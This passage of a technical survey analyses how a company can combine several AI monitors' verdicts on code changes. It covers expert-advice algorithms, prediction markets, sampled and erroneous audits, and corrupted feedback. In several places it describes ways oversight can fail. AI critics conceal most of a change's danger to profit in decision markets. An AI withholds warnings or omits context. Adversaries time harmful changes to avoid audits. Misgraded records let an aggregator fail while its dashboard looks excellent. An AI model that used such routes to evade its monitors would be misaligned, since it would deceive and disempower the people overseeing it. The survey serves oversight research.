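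The final price of 40% is Critic 2's opinion, because Critic 2 traded last and had enough money to undo the earlier trade. If they had traded in the other order, the price would have ended at 80%. The rule combines opinions only if later critics consider the current price when forming their own beliefs, or if their budgets limit how far they can move the price.

#### What the market maker can lose

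If outcome $i$ occurs, the market maker pays out $q_i$ and has collected $C(q)-C(0)$. $C(q)$ is at least $q_i$ because the sum inside the logarithm includes $e^{q_i/b}$, so the market maker loses at most $C(0)=b\ln n$, which is 69.3 for $b=100$ and two outcomes.

This limit applies to the subsidy the company pays and does not bound the error of the final price. The market maker's loss equals $b\ln(\text{final price}/\text{starting price})$ for the true outcome, so it approaches 69.3 only when the final price of that outcome is close to 100%. If critics push the price of "harmful" down to 1% and the change is harmful, the market maker earns 391 and the company lets the change through.

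The subsidy can still be expensive. Ten thousand separate markets that start at 50% could cost the company up to 693,000. If 100 of the 10,000 changes are harmful and each market starts at 1%, the maximum cost is about 56,000, because critics then earn very little for confirming that a harmless change is harmless.

### The market maker's prices are Hedge weights

Chen and Vaughan show that the price formula can be made identical to Hedge's formula for the chance of following each expert. The company would simulate a market with one kind of share for each of its ten monitors. Whenever monitor $i$ incurred a loss $\ell$, the company would sell $\varepsilon\ell$ of that monitor's shares to the market maker. The resulting prices would be Hedge's weights with learning rate $\eta=\varepsilon/b$. With $b=100$ and the earlier learning rate of 0.043, the company would sell 4.3 shares for each mistake.

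Chen and Vaughan then turn the limit on the market maker's loss into a limit on regret. If the market maker can lose at most $B$, and a number $\phi$ limits how fast prices respond to trades, regret over $T$ rounds is at most

$$\frac{B}{\varepsilon}+\frac{\varepsilon\phi T}{2}.$$

For Hanson's rule with $N$ experts, $B=b\ln N$ and $\phi=2/b$, and the best choice of $\varepsilon$ gives a regret bound of $2\sqrt{T\ln N}$. For ten monitors and 10,000 changes, that is 303, nearly three times the 107 from the direct proof. The advantage of this route is that it works for any market maker with a bounded loss and slowly changing prices. Markets with convex cost functions correspond exactly to a family of algorithms called Follow the Regularized Leader, which choose weights by minimizing past losses plus a penalty that keeps the weights from jumping. *An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated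 Market-Making* (Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan, 2010) uses the connection in the other direction, to design market makers with optimization methods.

The theorem doesn't imply that a real market among critics has low regret compared with the best critic. In a market on whether one change is harmful, the theorem's "experts" are the two outcomes and its "losses" are the trades. *Multi-period Trading Prediction Markets with Connections to Machine Learning* (2014) points out that Chen and Vaughan studied the market maker without modelling the traders directly. A guarantee relative to the best critic needs an assumption about how critics bet.

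### Critics that bet a share of their wealth

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, assume that every trader follows the Kelly rule, which maximizes expected log wealth. Here the critics are the experts, and each critic's wealth serves as its weight.

This market has no subsidy. An auctioneer finds the price at which buy and sell orders match, and critics ignore any effect of their own bets on the price. Suppose critic $i$ has wealth $w_i$, with total wealth equal to 1, and believes the change is harmful with probability $p_i$. Under the Kelly rule, it stakes a fraction $(p_i-p)/(1-p)$ of its wealth on "harmful" if the market price $p$ is below $p_i$, and a fraction $(p-p_i)/p$ on "harmless" if the price is above $p_i$. The guarantee follows in four steps.

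1. Critic $i$ wants $w_i(p_i-p)/\bigl(p(1-p)\bigr)$ "harmful" shares, where a negative number means a bet on the other side. These orders must add up to zero, which gives $p=\sum_i w_i p_i$. The price is the wealth-weighted average of the critics' beliefs.
2. When the bets pay out, critic $i$'s wealth changes by a factor of $p_i/p$ if the change was harmful and $(1-p_i)/(1-p)$ if it was harmless.
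3. In both cases, this factor is $e$ raised to the market's log loss minus the critic's. If $L$ and $L_i$ are their total log losses after any number of changes, critic $i$'s wealth is $w_i e^{L-L_i}$.
4. The bets only move money between critics, so no critic's wealth can exceed 1. Therefore $w_i e^{L-L_i}\le1$, or

$$L\le L_i+\ln\frac{1}{w_i}.$$

If the two critics from before start with equal wealth, the price is 60%. Critic 1 stakes half its wealth and Critic 2 stakes a third. If the change is harmful, Critic 1 ends up with two thirds of the money, so its opinion counts for twice as much as Critic 2's on the next change. If the change is harmless, Critic 2 ends up with three quarters of the money.

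If ten critics start with equal wealth, the market's total log loss exceeds the best critic's by at most $\ln10\approx2.3$, however many changes they judge. This is far less than the roughly 560 from a constant 1% forecast. The bound holds for any sequence of beliefs and outcomes, even if an adversary chooses them. The company can ask each AI critic for a probability and track the critics' wealth itself, so the critics don't need to care about money. This amounts to running Hedge on log loss with a learning rate of 1 and using the weighted average forecast.

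#### From log loss to oversight loss

The company cares about misses and false alarms, and the bound is less impressive for these. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should block any change whose probability of harm, according to the market, is above 1 in 101, or about 0.99%. Every miss then adds at least $\ln101\approx4.6$ to the market's log loss, because the market gave the harm a probability of at most 1 in 101. If the best critic has a log loss of 200, the market's is at most 202.3, so the company can miss at most 43 harmful changes.

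False alarms are harder to limit. Suppose all 10,000 changes are harmless, the best critic assigns each a 0.98% probability of harm, and the other nine assign 1.01%. Alone, the best critic would pass every change. But the critics barely disagree, so the bets transfer money slowly, and the market price stays above the threshold until the best critic owns about two thirds of the money. This takes nearly 9,500 changes, and the company blocks all of those changes even though the market's log loss is within 2.3 of the best critic's. Hedge avoids this problem if the company applies it directly to oversight loss, but its regret bound is then larger.

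#### Smaller stakes and sequential bets

Many gamblers stake only a fraction $\lambda$ of what the Kelly rule recommends. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is the same as making a full Kelly bet with the belief $\lambda p_i+(1-\lambda)p$, a weighted average of the gambler's own belief $p_i$ and the market price $p$. They simulated 100 traders with fixed beliefs over 150 rounds of an event with a 50% chance of occurring. With full Kelly bets, the price closely followed the event's frequency so far. With $\lambda=0.2$, it followed a frequency that discounted older rounds by 4% per round, so a result lost half its influence in about 17 rounds. Such a market would adapt faster after a model update, but its price would be noisier.

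Kutty and Sami (2011), in *Bounded-Regret Sequential Learning using Prediction Markets*, consider critics that report one after another and can read earlier reports. Each critic earns the amount by which its own report improves the forecast, so copying an earlier critic earns nothing. A critic's budget limits the damage it can do. They prove a bound on their algorithm's regret relative to an algorithm that is told which critics are honest, but the bound requires that the true parameters of each case become known afterwards. In the code example, that would mean learning that a change had, say, a 3% chance of being harmful, which no audit reveals. Their weaker results, which limit the damage from attackers and the information lost, require only the outcome.

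### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

These guarantees cover a fixed list of critics. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) constructs prices that no polynomial-time trading strategy can exploit. It addresses uncertainty about logical facts, such as whether a program ever returns a negative number. The answer follows from the program's code, but a reviewer may not have had time to work it out.

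Their market has a share for each logical sentence, worth \$1 if the sentence is true, while a slow process publishes proofs. A trader *exploits* the market if the most it could lose stays bounded while the most it could win grows without limit, judged by what the published proofs still allow. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) defines a *logical inductor* as a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits. Garrabrant and colleagues build one from three parts:

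- *MarketMaker* predicts how a given trader will respond to each possible set of prices, and finds prices at which the trader can win almost nothing. It allows at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$, so less than \$1 in total. Traders must respond continuously to prices, since otherwise no such prices need exist.
- *Budgeter* scales down a trader's bets so that it never loses more than a set budget.
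- *TradingFirm* runs through a list of all efficient traders, adding one each day, and combines them into a single trader. The $k$th trader with budget $b$ gets weight $2^{-k-b}$.

MarketMaker then sets prices against TradingFirm. If any efficient trader could exploit those prices, TradingFirm could too, and MarketMaker has ruled that out.

The criterion gives no rate of convergence because it only distinguishes finite winnings from infinite ones, so a trader that wins a million dollars and then stops hasn't exploited the market. The construction implies a ceiling on each trader's winnings, but it is too high to be useful for most traders. TradingFirm wins less than \$1 and its members lose at most \$2 between them after weighting, so trader $k$ with budget $b$ can win at most $3\times2^{k+b}$ dollars. For the eleventh trader on the list and a budget of \$1, that is \$12,288. A trader that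 buys one share per change over 10,000 code changes can't win more than \$10,000 in any case, so the ceiling adds nothing for this trader or any later one. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical.

A finite version does have a regret bound. *Online Learning 1*, a forum post describing an idea of Jessica Taylor's, treats each expert as a rule for correcting the aggregator's forecast. One expert might always raise the forecast for changes to login code. The aggregator chooses a forecast that the experts' corrections, averaged by weight, leave unchanged, and then updates the weights as in ordinary online learning. Its regret is low compared with following any one expert's corrections. According to the post, this fixed point may be very hard to compute. That problem arises when the forecast has many components, but for a single probability of harm,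 the company can find the fixed point by repeatedly halving an interval.

### AI safety via market making

Evan Hubinger's 2020 proposal *AI safety via market making* uses a market in a different way. The market maker is a trained AI model, and the only trader is a second model that produces arguments. Given a question, training runs in a loop:

1. The market maker predicts what a human will believe about the question at the end of the process.
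2. The adversary writes an argument meant to move the human's opinion as far as possible from that prediction.
3. The market maker sees the argument and predicts again. The loop continues until its predictions stop changing.

After training, the developer discards the adversary and keeps the market maker. If no further argument can move its prediction, the prediction should match what the human would believe after hearing every relevant argument. A false argument should have no lasting effect, because the adversary can earn a reward in the next round by exposing it.

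Both models must be *myopic*, meaning that each optimizes only its result in the current round. An adversary that also optimized for later rounds could get more reward by releasing information in small pieces. Hubinger considers the myopia requirement an advantage over debate, since he expects it to be easier to check whether a model plans ahead at all than whether it plans beyond the end of a debate.

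The process aims for a settled human opinion, which may be wrong. Hubinger acknowledges that people might find false arguments more convincing than true ones, and a commenter on his post makes the same point about opinions that no longer change. The commenter also doubts that the method can match debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge. In the best case, the market maker predicts what a human would think after reading a certain number of arguments. In debate, a transcript of the same length would ideally represent an exponentially larger tree of arguments, because the judge needs to see only one branch.

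Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, extend the idea to decisions other than yes-or-no forecasts. They first show that an AI rewarded for the immediate effect of its information can gain by leaving out context. Suppose the estimated chance of an event starts at 10%, a striking claim raises it to 40%, and the claim's full context lowers it to 20%. The AI would earn more by giving only the claim. Their mechanism therefore waits until the end and rewards each contribution for how much it improved the decision, judged using everything revealed by then.

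Even then, an AI may withhold a true and useful warning. In the researchers' example, a cheap argument would counter the warning, and answering that argument would cost 100. The AI expects someone to make the cheap argument and nobody to pay for the answer, so it says nothing. The researchers hope to prove a limit on how much value can be lost in such cases, but haven't yet done so.

#### The 2025 experiments

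Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested a version of Hubinger's loop with existing language models. The same model played both roles. As market maker, it gave a claim, its reasoning and a probability. As trader, it argued for the largest possible change in that probability. The exchange ended after ten judgments or when the last three probabilities lay within 0.2 of each other. Gho and colleagues then compared the accuracy of the final judgment with that of the first. This table shows the average change for each family of models, in percentage points:

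| Test | GPT (5 models) | Qwen3 (7 models) | Llama 3 (4 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Scruples (everyday dilemmas) | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| ETHICS, common sense | +1.8 | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| ETHICS, justice | −1.0 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

Results varied widely around these averages. Qwen3 14B gained 20 points on the justice questions and Llama 70B gained 17 on TruthfulQA, while GPT-OSS-120B got worse on four of the five tests. Scores fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and test, and 20 of those 22 involved one of the nine GPT and Llama models.

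It is hard to know how much of the gain came from the market, because the baseline was a single first answer. A model that reconsidered its answer several times without a market might also have improved. Gho and colleagues report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate, though debate sometimes produced larger gains over its own baseline. They assumed that both roles acted in good faith, and because one model played both, the trader probably shares the market maker's blind spots.

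Neither Hubinger's proposal nor these experiments come with a regret bound. The experiments carried no weights over from one question to the next. A company could use such a loop to produce each critic's forecast and then combine the forecasts with Hedge or Kelly betting, but the regret guarantee would come from the second step.

### Who settles the bets

A market on whether a change is harmful can pay out only once someone finds out whether it is. In the running example this takes an audit, so a market with ten critics needs as much verified feedback as Hedge does. Some proposed markets settle without verified feedback.

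*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier design, the self-resolving market. This market ends at random after one of the reports and pays the earlier participants according to how well they predicted the final one. Honest reporting is an equilibrium under that design's assumptions. But the payments don't depend on the truth, so if all ten critics overlook the same vulnerability, the market rewards them for agreeing that the change is safe.

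Hossain and colleagues propose to settle the market using evidence that the traders submit. They modify Hanson's rule so that $b$ falls as good evidence accumulates. A critic that submits good evidence without changing the price earns money without risk. If its evidence lowers $b$ from 100 to 90 while the price is 50%, it earns 6.9 whatever the outcome. The market maker's total loss still can't exceed the starting value of $b$ times $\ln n$.

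The expected payment for evidence is highest when the market is undecided. At a price of 1%, the same evidence earns only 0.56 on average if the price is accurate. Most code changes would start near that price, so critics would have little reason to document that a change is safe. A critic with proof of harm could still make a large profit by betting that the change is harmful.

The market closes after $K$ pieces of evidence. Each outcome is scored by the share of evidence that supports it, and a lottery with weights $e^{\text{score}/\tau}$ picks the winner. The randomness discourages critics from hiding evidence that would hurt their bets. With two outcomes, a critic who holds a fraction $f$ of the evidence can shift the probability of either outcome by at most $f/(2\tau)$ by withholding it. For a critic with 10% of the evidence, that is 5 percentage points at $\tau=1$. But at this setting,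 even if all the evidence shows that a change is harmful, the market has a 27% chance of settling on "harmless". Setting $\tau=0.1$ makes that error negligible but raises the same critic's limit to 50 points. Hossain and colleagues reply that the company can decide from the evidence itself and use the lottery only to determine the payments.

Critics might also submit fabricated evidence, which could earn a reward and tilt the lottery towards their bets. In the proposal, an AI judge accepts or rejects each piece of evidence. Anyone can challenge the decision by putting up money, which they lose if the judge keeps its first answer after reading their objection. The company then relies on another AI overseer to establish the truth, which is still useful if individual pieces of evidence are easier to check than the whole change. For example, the company can verify that an input crashes the program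 by running it, but an argument that a change contains no hidden vulnerability is much harder to check.

### When the price decides what the company learns

In a *decision market*, unlike the markets described so far, the price affects whether we learn the truth. Suppose the company blocks every change whose price reaches 10%, voids bets on blocked changes, and can observe harm only from changes that run.

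Suppose the price is 5% and a critic believes the chance of harm is 30%. If the critic reports honestly and moves the price to 30%, the company blocks the change and the critic earns nothing. If it stops at 9.9%, the change goes through and, with $b=100$, the critic expects to earn 16.8. The critic therefore expects to earn more by concealing most of the danger and letting the change go through. The scoring rule is still proper for bets that pay out, but the critic's report determines whether its bet pays out.

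The company can restore the incentive by auditing 5% of blocked changes, chosen at random after trading ends, and multiplying the profits and losses on those changes by 20. A critic that cares only about expected profit then does best by reporting honestly, because its expected profit is the same as if the company discovered the truth about every change. In this example, honesty earns 32.4 on average. However, the sums at stake on the audited changes are 20 times larger. A market that starts at a 5% probability of harm could cost the company about 6,000 on a single harmful change, compared with 300 if the company audited every blocked change.

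## Learning from few audits and from wrong ones

So far the regret bounds have relied on premise 1, that the aggregator sees every monitor's true loss on every change. Auditing all 10,000 changes would take a full working year, while auditing 500 takes about 100 hours. Hedge can learn from this 5% sample if the results are multiplied by 20, the same method that keeps critics honest in a decision market. A smaller sample weakens the guarantee by a known amount. Wrong audits are harder to deal with, because the company may not know they are wrong.

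### Auditing a random sample

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, call this problem *label-efficient prediction*. If the company can afford $m$ audits, it tosses a biased coin for each change and audits with probability $q=m/T$, which is 5% here. Hedge then uses the estimated loss

$$\tilde\ell_{t,i}=\begin{cases}\ell_{t,i}/q & \text{if the company audits change } t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

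The company audits one time in twenty, at random, and counts each mistake it finds as 20, so the estimate is correct on average. This is called *importance weighting*. The audits have to be random because an adversary that could predict them would put its harmful changes where it expected no audit.

The estimates are noisier than the true losses, so the part of the regret bound that comes from overreacting to individual losses grows by a factor of $1/q$:

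$$R_T\le\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{2q}.$$

With the best learning rate, this bound is $T\sqrt{2\ln N/m}$, or 960 for ten monitors and 500 audits. As with full auditing, a proof that uses Hoeffding's lemma halves it to 480. Cutting the audits by a factor of 20 therefore makes the guarantee about 4.5 times weaker.

The regret per change depends only on the number of audits. With 500 audits it is at most 4.8 percentage points, whether the company reviews ten thousand changes or a million. No algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that, even with only two monitors, any algorithm has a total regret of at least $0.14\,T/\sqrt m$ on some sequence of changes, which is 63 for ten thousand changes and 500 audits.

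These bounds are on expected regret, so the regret in a single run can exceed them if the sample is unlucky. The theorem for a single run allows a regret of about 8,300 on 10,000 changes at 95% confidence, which makes the guarantee nearly worthless. Its constants are probably much larger than necessary.

The bound is again tighter when one monitor is good. Hedge's weights change only after an audit, so the procedure amounts to running Hedge on the 500 audited changes. These are a random sample, so the expected loss on all changes is 20 times the expected loss on the sample. If one monitor is perfect, Hedge can keep its expected mistakes to about 2.3 on the sample and 46 overall. If the best monitor makes 500 mistakes across all changes, the small-loss bound is about 246 extra mistakes.

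Learning from few audits is difficult when harm is rare, because a random sample of 500 changes contains only about five of the 100 harmful ones. That gives the company very little evidence about which monitors miss harm. If each miss adds 100 to the loss and Monitor B is the best of the ten, with a loss of 900, the small-loss guarantee rises from 1,710 with full auditing to about 7,400 with sampling, compared with a loss of 10,000 from passing every change.

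### Choosing what to audit

When all ten monitors agree on a change, auditing it gives them all the same loss and leaves Hedge's probabilities unchanged, so the company can skip it without weakening its guarantee relative to the best monitor. If the monitors disagree on 2,000 of the 10,000 changes, 500 audits cover a quarter of the disputed ones, and the regret bound falls from 480 to 96. But a company that audits only disagreements will never discover a vulnerability that all ten monitors miss. Regret doesn't include these shared errors, so the company needs to reserve some audits for unanimous verdicts.

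*Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (Castro, Hellström and van Erven, 2023) gives an algorithm that adjusts how often it requests the right answer as it runs. It requests enough answers to keep regret optimal in the worst case, and far fewer on easier problems. In simulations with 225 experts and 50,000 rounds, its regret was only slightly higher than with every answer available.

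The timing of an audit also matters. If the company audits a change before deciding on it, it can act on the result and avoid a mistake that the best monitor might have made. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) proves a regret bound for $k$ such audits of

$$2\min\left\{T\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{k}},\ \frac{T^2\ln N}{k^2}\right\}.$$

With 500 audits, this bound is about 1,840, which is worse than the bound for ordinary random audits because of the constants. With 2,000 audits it falls to 115, close to what Hedge achieves when everything is audited afterwards.

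Finally, an audit should check whether the AI's own answer is acceptable. Many tasks have several acceptable answers, and an auditor might write one reference solution without checking the AI's. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) shows that with only such reference solutions as feedback, regret can grow in proportion to $T$ even when the learner chooses among only three hypotheses. If the learner also finds out whether its own answer was acceptable, regret grows roughly as $\sqrt T$. A company's auditors should therefore judge the code change itself and not its resemblance to a reference solution.

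### Feedback on one monitor or one decision

A company that saves money by running only one of its ten monitors on each change learns nothing from an audit about the other nine. This is known as *bandit* feedback, after the gambler who sees only the payout of the slot machine he plays. According to *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2015), the best possible regret is of order $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ with full feedback and $\sqrt{NT}$ with bandit feedback. For $T = 10{,}000$, leaving out constants, these are about 152 and 316 with ten monitors, and 263 and 3,162 with a thousand. Hedge's regret grows slowly with the number of monitors only because each audit scores all of them.

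In an intermediate case, every monitor gives advice but the company sees only the loss from the decision it took. With two options this is all the information it needs, because if passing was wrong then blocking was right. With $K$ options, *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice* (Chase, Ito and Mehalel, 2025) shows that the best possible regret is of order $\sqrt{TK\ln(N/K)}$. If the company can pass a change, block it or send it back for revision, that is about 190, again without constants.

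#### Learning only from what was passed, or only from what was blocked

Often the company can see the result of only one of the two decisions. A change it passes may crash the product, but a change it blocks never runs, so the company doesn't learn whether it would have caused a crash. This problem is called *apple tasting*, because the only way to find out whether an apple is rotten is to bite into it. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a spam filter, whose users rarely check the messages it removes.

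Their algorithm is a version of Hedge with importance weighting. It takes the revealing option slightly more often than the weighted vote recommends and divides each observed loss by the probability that it took that option. Its regret is at most $3\sqrt{T\ln N}$, or 455 in the running example. To get this bound, the company must take the revealing option about 1% of the time even when every monitor advises against it.

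If only passing a change reveals whether it is harmful, exploration means releasing about 1% of the changes that all ten monitors want to block. If the panel would have stopped 95 harmful changes, about one of them gets through. It would be safer to run that 1% in isolation, where the changes can do no damage. If only blocking a change reveals whether it is harmful, because a person reviews every blocked change, exploration means blocking about 1% of the changes that look harmless. That takes about 100 reviews and releases nothing harmful.

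The same asymmetry appears when one monitor is perfect. Suppose people review only blocked changes. The company can block a change whenever any monitor still on the panel objects, and drop the monitors that objected if the review finds the change harmless. The perfect monitor is never dropped, so no harmful change gets through, and each false alarm removes at least one of the other nine. The company therefore makes at most nine mistakes, all of them false alarms. If it learns only from changes it passes, it can instead pass a change whenever any remaining monitor approves, and drop the monitors that approved if the change proves harmful. It again makes at most nine mistakes, but they are all misses.

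Some harms stay hidden even after the company passes the change that causes them. A backdoor, for example, may do nothing for years, so a lack of problems in production is weak evidence that the monitors were right.

### Language models as experts, with few checks

*Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) studies how to send each prompt to the most suitable of several language models when feedback is limited. These models answer prompts rather than monitor another AI, but learning which one to trust is a similar problem.

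Each prompt becomes a list of $d$ numbers, $x_t$. Model $a$ has an unknown list of the same length, $\theta_a$, and the expected quality of its answer is the inner product $\langle\theta_a,x_t\rangle$. The comparator is the best model for each prompt, which is much stronger than the best single model overall. But the theory requires this linear formula to be correct and each $\theta_a$ to stay fixed, so it doesn't cover a model that changes after an update.

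The algorithm requests feedback $m$ times, at regular intervals. Each time, it chooses from all earlier prompts the one that adds the most information, roughly the one least like those it has already checked. If feedback covers all the models' answers, regret is of order $dT/\sqrt m$, up to logarithmic factors. If it covers only the answer of the model that was used, regret is larger by a factor of $\sqrt K$ for $K$ models. Wei and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order $T\sqrt{d/m}$ when feedback covers all the answers, so in the worst case regret can't fall faster than $1/\sqrt m$ as feedback increases.

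They tested the algorithm on RouterBench and Nectar, two collections of prompts with scored answers from several models. The table gives total regret on Nectar for six models and 60,000 prompts, averaged over five runs. The baseline checks only the current prompt, never an earlier one.

| Checks | All six models scored: looking back | All six models scored: baseline | One model scored: looking back | One model scored: baseline |
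|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 673 | 632 | 3,583 | 3,790 |
| 2,000 | 441 | 408 | 3,084 | 3,580 |
| 5,000 | 214 | 219 | 2,296 | 3,021 |
| 10,000 | 128 | 129 | 1,839 | 2,538 |
| 20,000 | 74 | 76 | 1,568 | 2,091 |

Scoring every model mattered far more than choosing which prompts to score. Choosing the prompts carefully reduced regret by 5% to 28% when each check covered only one model. When each check covered all six, the simple baseline did slightly better at the two smallest budgets, and the differences at larger budgets were within the variation between runs.

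The theorem doesn't predict regret as low as the measured 673. With $d=40$ and 1,000 checks, $dT/\sqrt m$ is about 76,000, which exceeds the largest regret possible on 60,000 prompts. The experiment is encouraging evidence that a few checks can be enough on ordinary data, where nobody is trying to mislead the algorithm. But the scores in Nectar are GPT-4's judgments of the answers, so low regret here means that the algorithm learned to choose the models whose answers GPT-4 prefers.

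### When the auditor makes mistakes

Human auditors have their own biases. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which people checked answers from an AI they knew was usually, but not always, right. In the main experiment, participants became more confident in the AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed earlier, more optimistic results and found that the human evaluators had probably benefited from knowledge the models lacked. That advantage shrinks as models improve, so audits of more capable systems may be less reliable.

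Random audit errors raise the regret bound only modestly. Suppose the auditor gives the wrong verdict on 10% of changes, independently and equally often for harmful and harmless ones. A monitor with a true loss of $\ell$ has an expected recorded loss of $0.1+0.8\,\ell$. The monitors keep their order, but the differences between them shrink by a fifth, so the regret bound rises from 107 to 134. *Prediction with expert advice under additive noise* (Bhatt and Kostina, 2025) works out the limits for other kinds of random noise, such as Gaussian errors.

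*Online Learning with Nasty Experts* (Papagiannis, Szpankowski and Wu, 2025) goes further for the case where one expert is perfect. The error rate may vary from case to case, and the learner need not know it, as long as it stays below some level under 50%. The expected number of mistakes then has a bound that doesn't grow with $T$.

Systematic errors are much worse. An auditor that can't recognize a certain vulnerability marks the monitor that found it as wrong and the monitors that missed it as right. Hedge then moves weight away from the monitor the company most needs. More audits by the same auditor only speed this up.

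#### One verdict per change

The *corruption budget* $C$ limits the total difference between the recorded losses and the true ones. *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (Amir, Attias and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the sum, over all rounds, of the largest error in any expert's recorded loss. This definition suits the running example because the auditor gives one verdict per change, and a wrong verdict reverses the recorded losses of all ten monitors at once. If every mistake counts as a loss of 1, $C$ is the number of wrong audits.

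Amir and colleagues observe that such errors add at most $2C$ to the regret, because the aggregator's true loss can be up to $C$ higher than recorded and the best monitor's up to $C$ lower. If the company audits every change and 100 audits are wrong, its regret is at most $107+200=307$, whatever the pattern of errors.

Their main theorem assumes that the true losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution and that the best monitor leads the next by an average of $\Delta$ per change. Hedge with a gradually falling learning rate then has regret of order $\ln N/\Delta+C$, however many changes there are, and the company doesn't need to know $\Delta$ or $C$. *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (2021) confirms that this is the best possible rate when only the learner's observations are corrupted.

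Only 100 of the 10,000 changes are harmful, so an auditor that calls every change harmless has an error rate of just 1%. Judged by that auditor, a monitor that passes everything would have the best record. If a miss adds 100 to a monitor's loss, each of the auditor's 100 errors can distort that loss by 100, so $2C$ is 20,000 and the guarantee is useless. The company therefore needs to know how often the auditor misses harmful changes, which it can't work out from the overall error rate.

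### When each monitor gets its own grade

The auditor may instead grade every monitor separately, for example when an AI judge reads each critic's written report and scores it. It can then be wrong about different critics at different times. Papagiannis and colleagues introduced a model for this, and Sima, Papagiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Online Learning with Adversarially Corrupted Experts*, settled most of the questions it left open. There are two conditions:

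$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left|\ell_{t,i}-\tilde\ell_{t,i}\right|\le C\ \text{ for every monitor } i,\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_{t,i^*}=0\ \text{ for some monitor } i^*.$$

Here $\tilde\ell$ is the recorded loss. The first condition allows up to $C$ of error for each monitor, so with ten monitors the errors can add up to $10C$. The second requires one monitor to be perfect, although its record may show up to $C$ mistakes. The aim is to keep the aggregator's true loss low using only the records.

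#### A loss that no algorithm can avoid

The best achievable loss is of order $C\log N$. An example with eight monitors and three stages of $C$ changes each shows why. In the first stage, a random half of the monitors are wrong on every change, but the auditor grades all eight as right. The aggregator can't tell them apart, so it follows a wrong monitor half the time and loses $C/2$ on average. In the second stage, the auditor correctly grades those four as wrong, but two of the remaining four are wrong and graded as right. In the third stage, one of the last two is wrong and graded as right.

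The expected loss is $3C/2$, or 150 for $C=100$. One monitor was never wrong, and the auditor misgraded each of the others during only one stage, so every monitor stayed within its budget. Each halving of the panel adds $C/2$ to the expected loss, so the loss grows logarithmically with the number of monitors. Knowing $C$ in advance doesn't reduce this loss.

If the company does know $C$, a simple rule comes close to this limit. The company follows a random monitor from the panel and drops any monitor whose recorded loss exceeds $C$. This rule never drops the perfect monitor and always drops a monitor whose true loss exceeds $2C$. Papagiannis and colleagues prove that the total true loss is at most $(2C+1)\ln N+2C$, which is about 663 for ten monitors and $C=100$.

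#### How Hedge can lose far more than its records show

Hedge with a constant learning rate can do much worse. Papagiannis and colleagues construct an example with stages of $C$ changes:

1. In the first stage, the auditor wrongly gives the perfect monitor a loss on every change. Its weight falls to $e^{-\eta C}$.
2. At the start of the next stage, all the other monitors are wrong. The auditor grades them as wrong too, except for one favourite, which it grades as right. After $(\ln N)/\eta$ changes, the favourite has $N$ times the weight of each of the others.
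3. For the rest of that stage, only the favourite is wrong, but the auditor records no losses for anyone. Hedge keeps following the favourite at least half the time.
4. The next stage repeats this with a new favourite. It can continue until the other monitors' weights have fallen as low as the perfect monitor's.

There are about $\eta C/\ln N$ such stages, and each adds at least $C/2$ to the true loss, which is therefore of order $\eta C^2/\ln N$. With a million changes, a thousand monitors, $C=1{,}000$ and $\eta=1$, the true loss can exceed 70,000, while Hedge's recorded loss is at most about 1,600. The company's dashboard would show excellent results while its aggregator failed on one change in fourteen.

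Growth of order $C^2$ requires a large panel, because every stage uses up another monitor's budget. With ten monitors, the true loss can exceed the recorded loss by at most $10C$. Growth of order $C^2$ is a danger for a company that grades hundreds of critics separately, such as differently prompted copies of one model.

Sima and colleagues explain the gap between recorded and true loss by showing that a monitor's wrong grades can hurt the aggregator by at most $C$ times the largest share of the weight that monitor ever holds. The damage is therefore limited unless many monitors each hold a large share at different times. Sima and colleagues also prove that the monitors' largest shares add up to at most $1+\ln N+\eta C$.

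A slower learning rate helps because it shrinks the last term. At $\eta=1/C$ that term is only 1, and the total true loss is of order $C\ln N$, which matches the lower limit. In the example with a thousand monitors, the guarantee becomes about 17,000. To get $N$ times the weight of the others, a favourite would now need about $C\ln N$ false grades, more than its budget allows.

### Restarting when the guess is too low

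The company would have to know $C$ to set this learning rate, and it usually won't. Sima and colleagues prove that for large panels, every schedule that instead adjusts the rate as recorded losses come in can lead to a loss of order $C^\beta$, for any $\beta$ below 1.5.

In the proof, the algorithm can fail whether it learns slowly or quickly. In the early rounds, monitors accumulate different numbers of recorded losses. If the algorithm learns slowly and the records turn out to be mostly right, it follows bad monitors for too long. If it learns quickly, it gives the monitors very different weights. The adversary then lets the monitor with the most weight be wrong for a long time while it receives good grades, reveals its errors, and does the same with the monitor that has the next most weight. Lowering the learning rate at that point doesn't help, because the early differences remain in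 the weights.

The proof by Sima and colleagues assumes that each past loss keeps the learning rate of its own round. It therefore doesn't directly cover the version of Hedge that Amir and colleagues use, which applies the current rate to the whole history and so shrinks old differences. Amir and colleagues found that this version is more robust to corruption in their own model.

Restarting solves the problem by erasing those differences:

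1. Start with a guess of 1 for $C$, give every monitor weight 1, and run Hedge with a learning rate of 1 divided by the guess.
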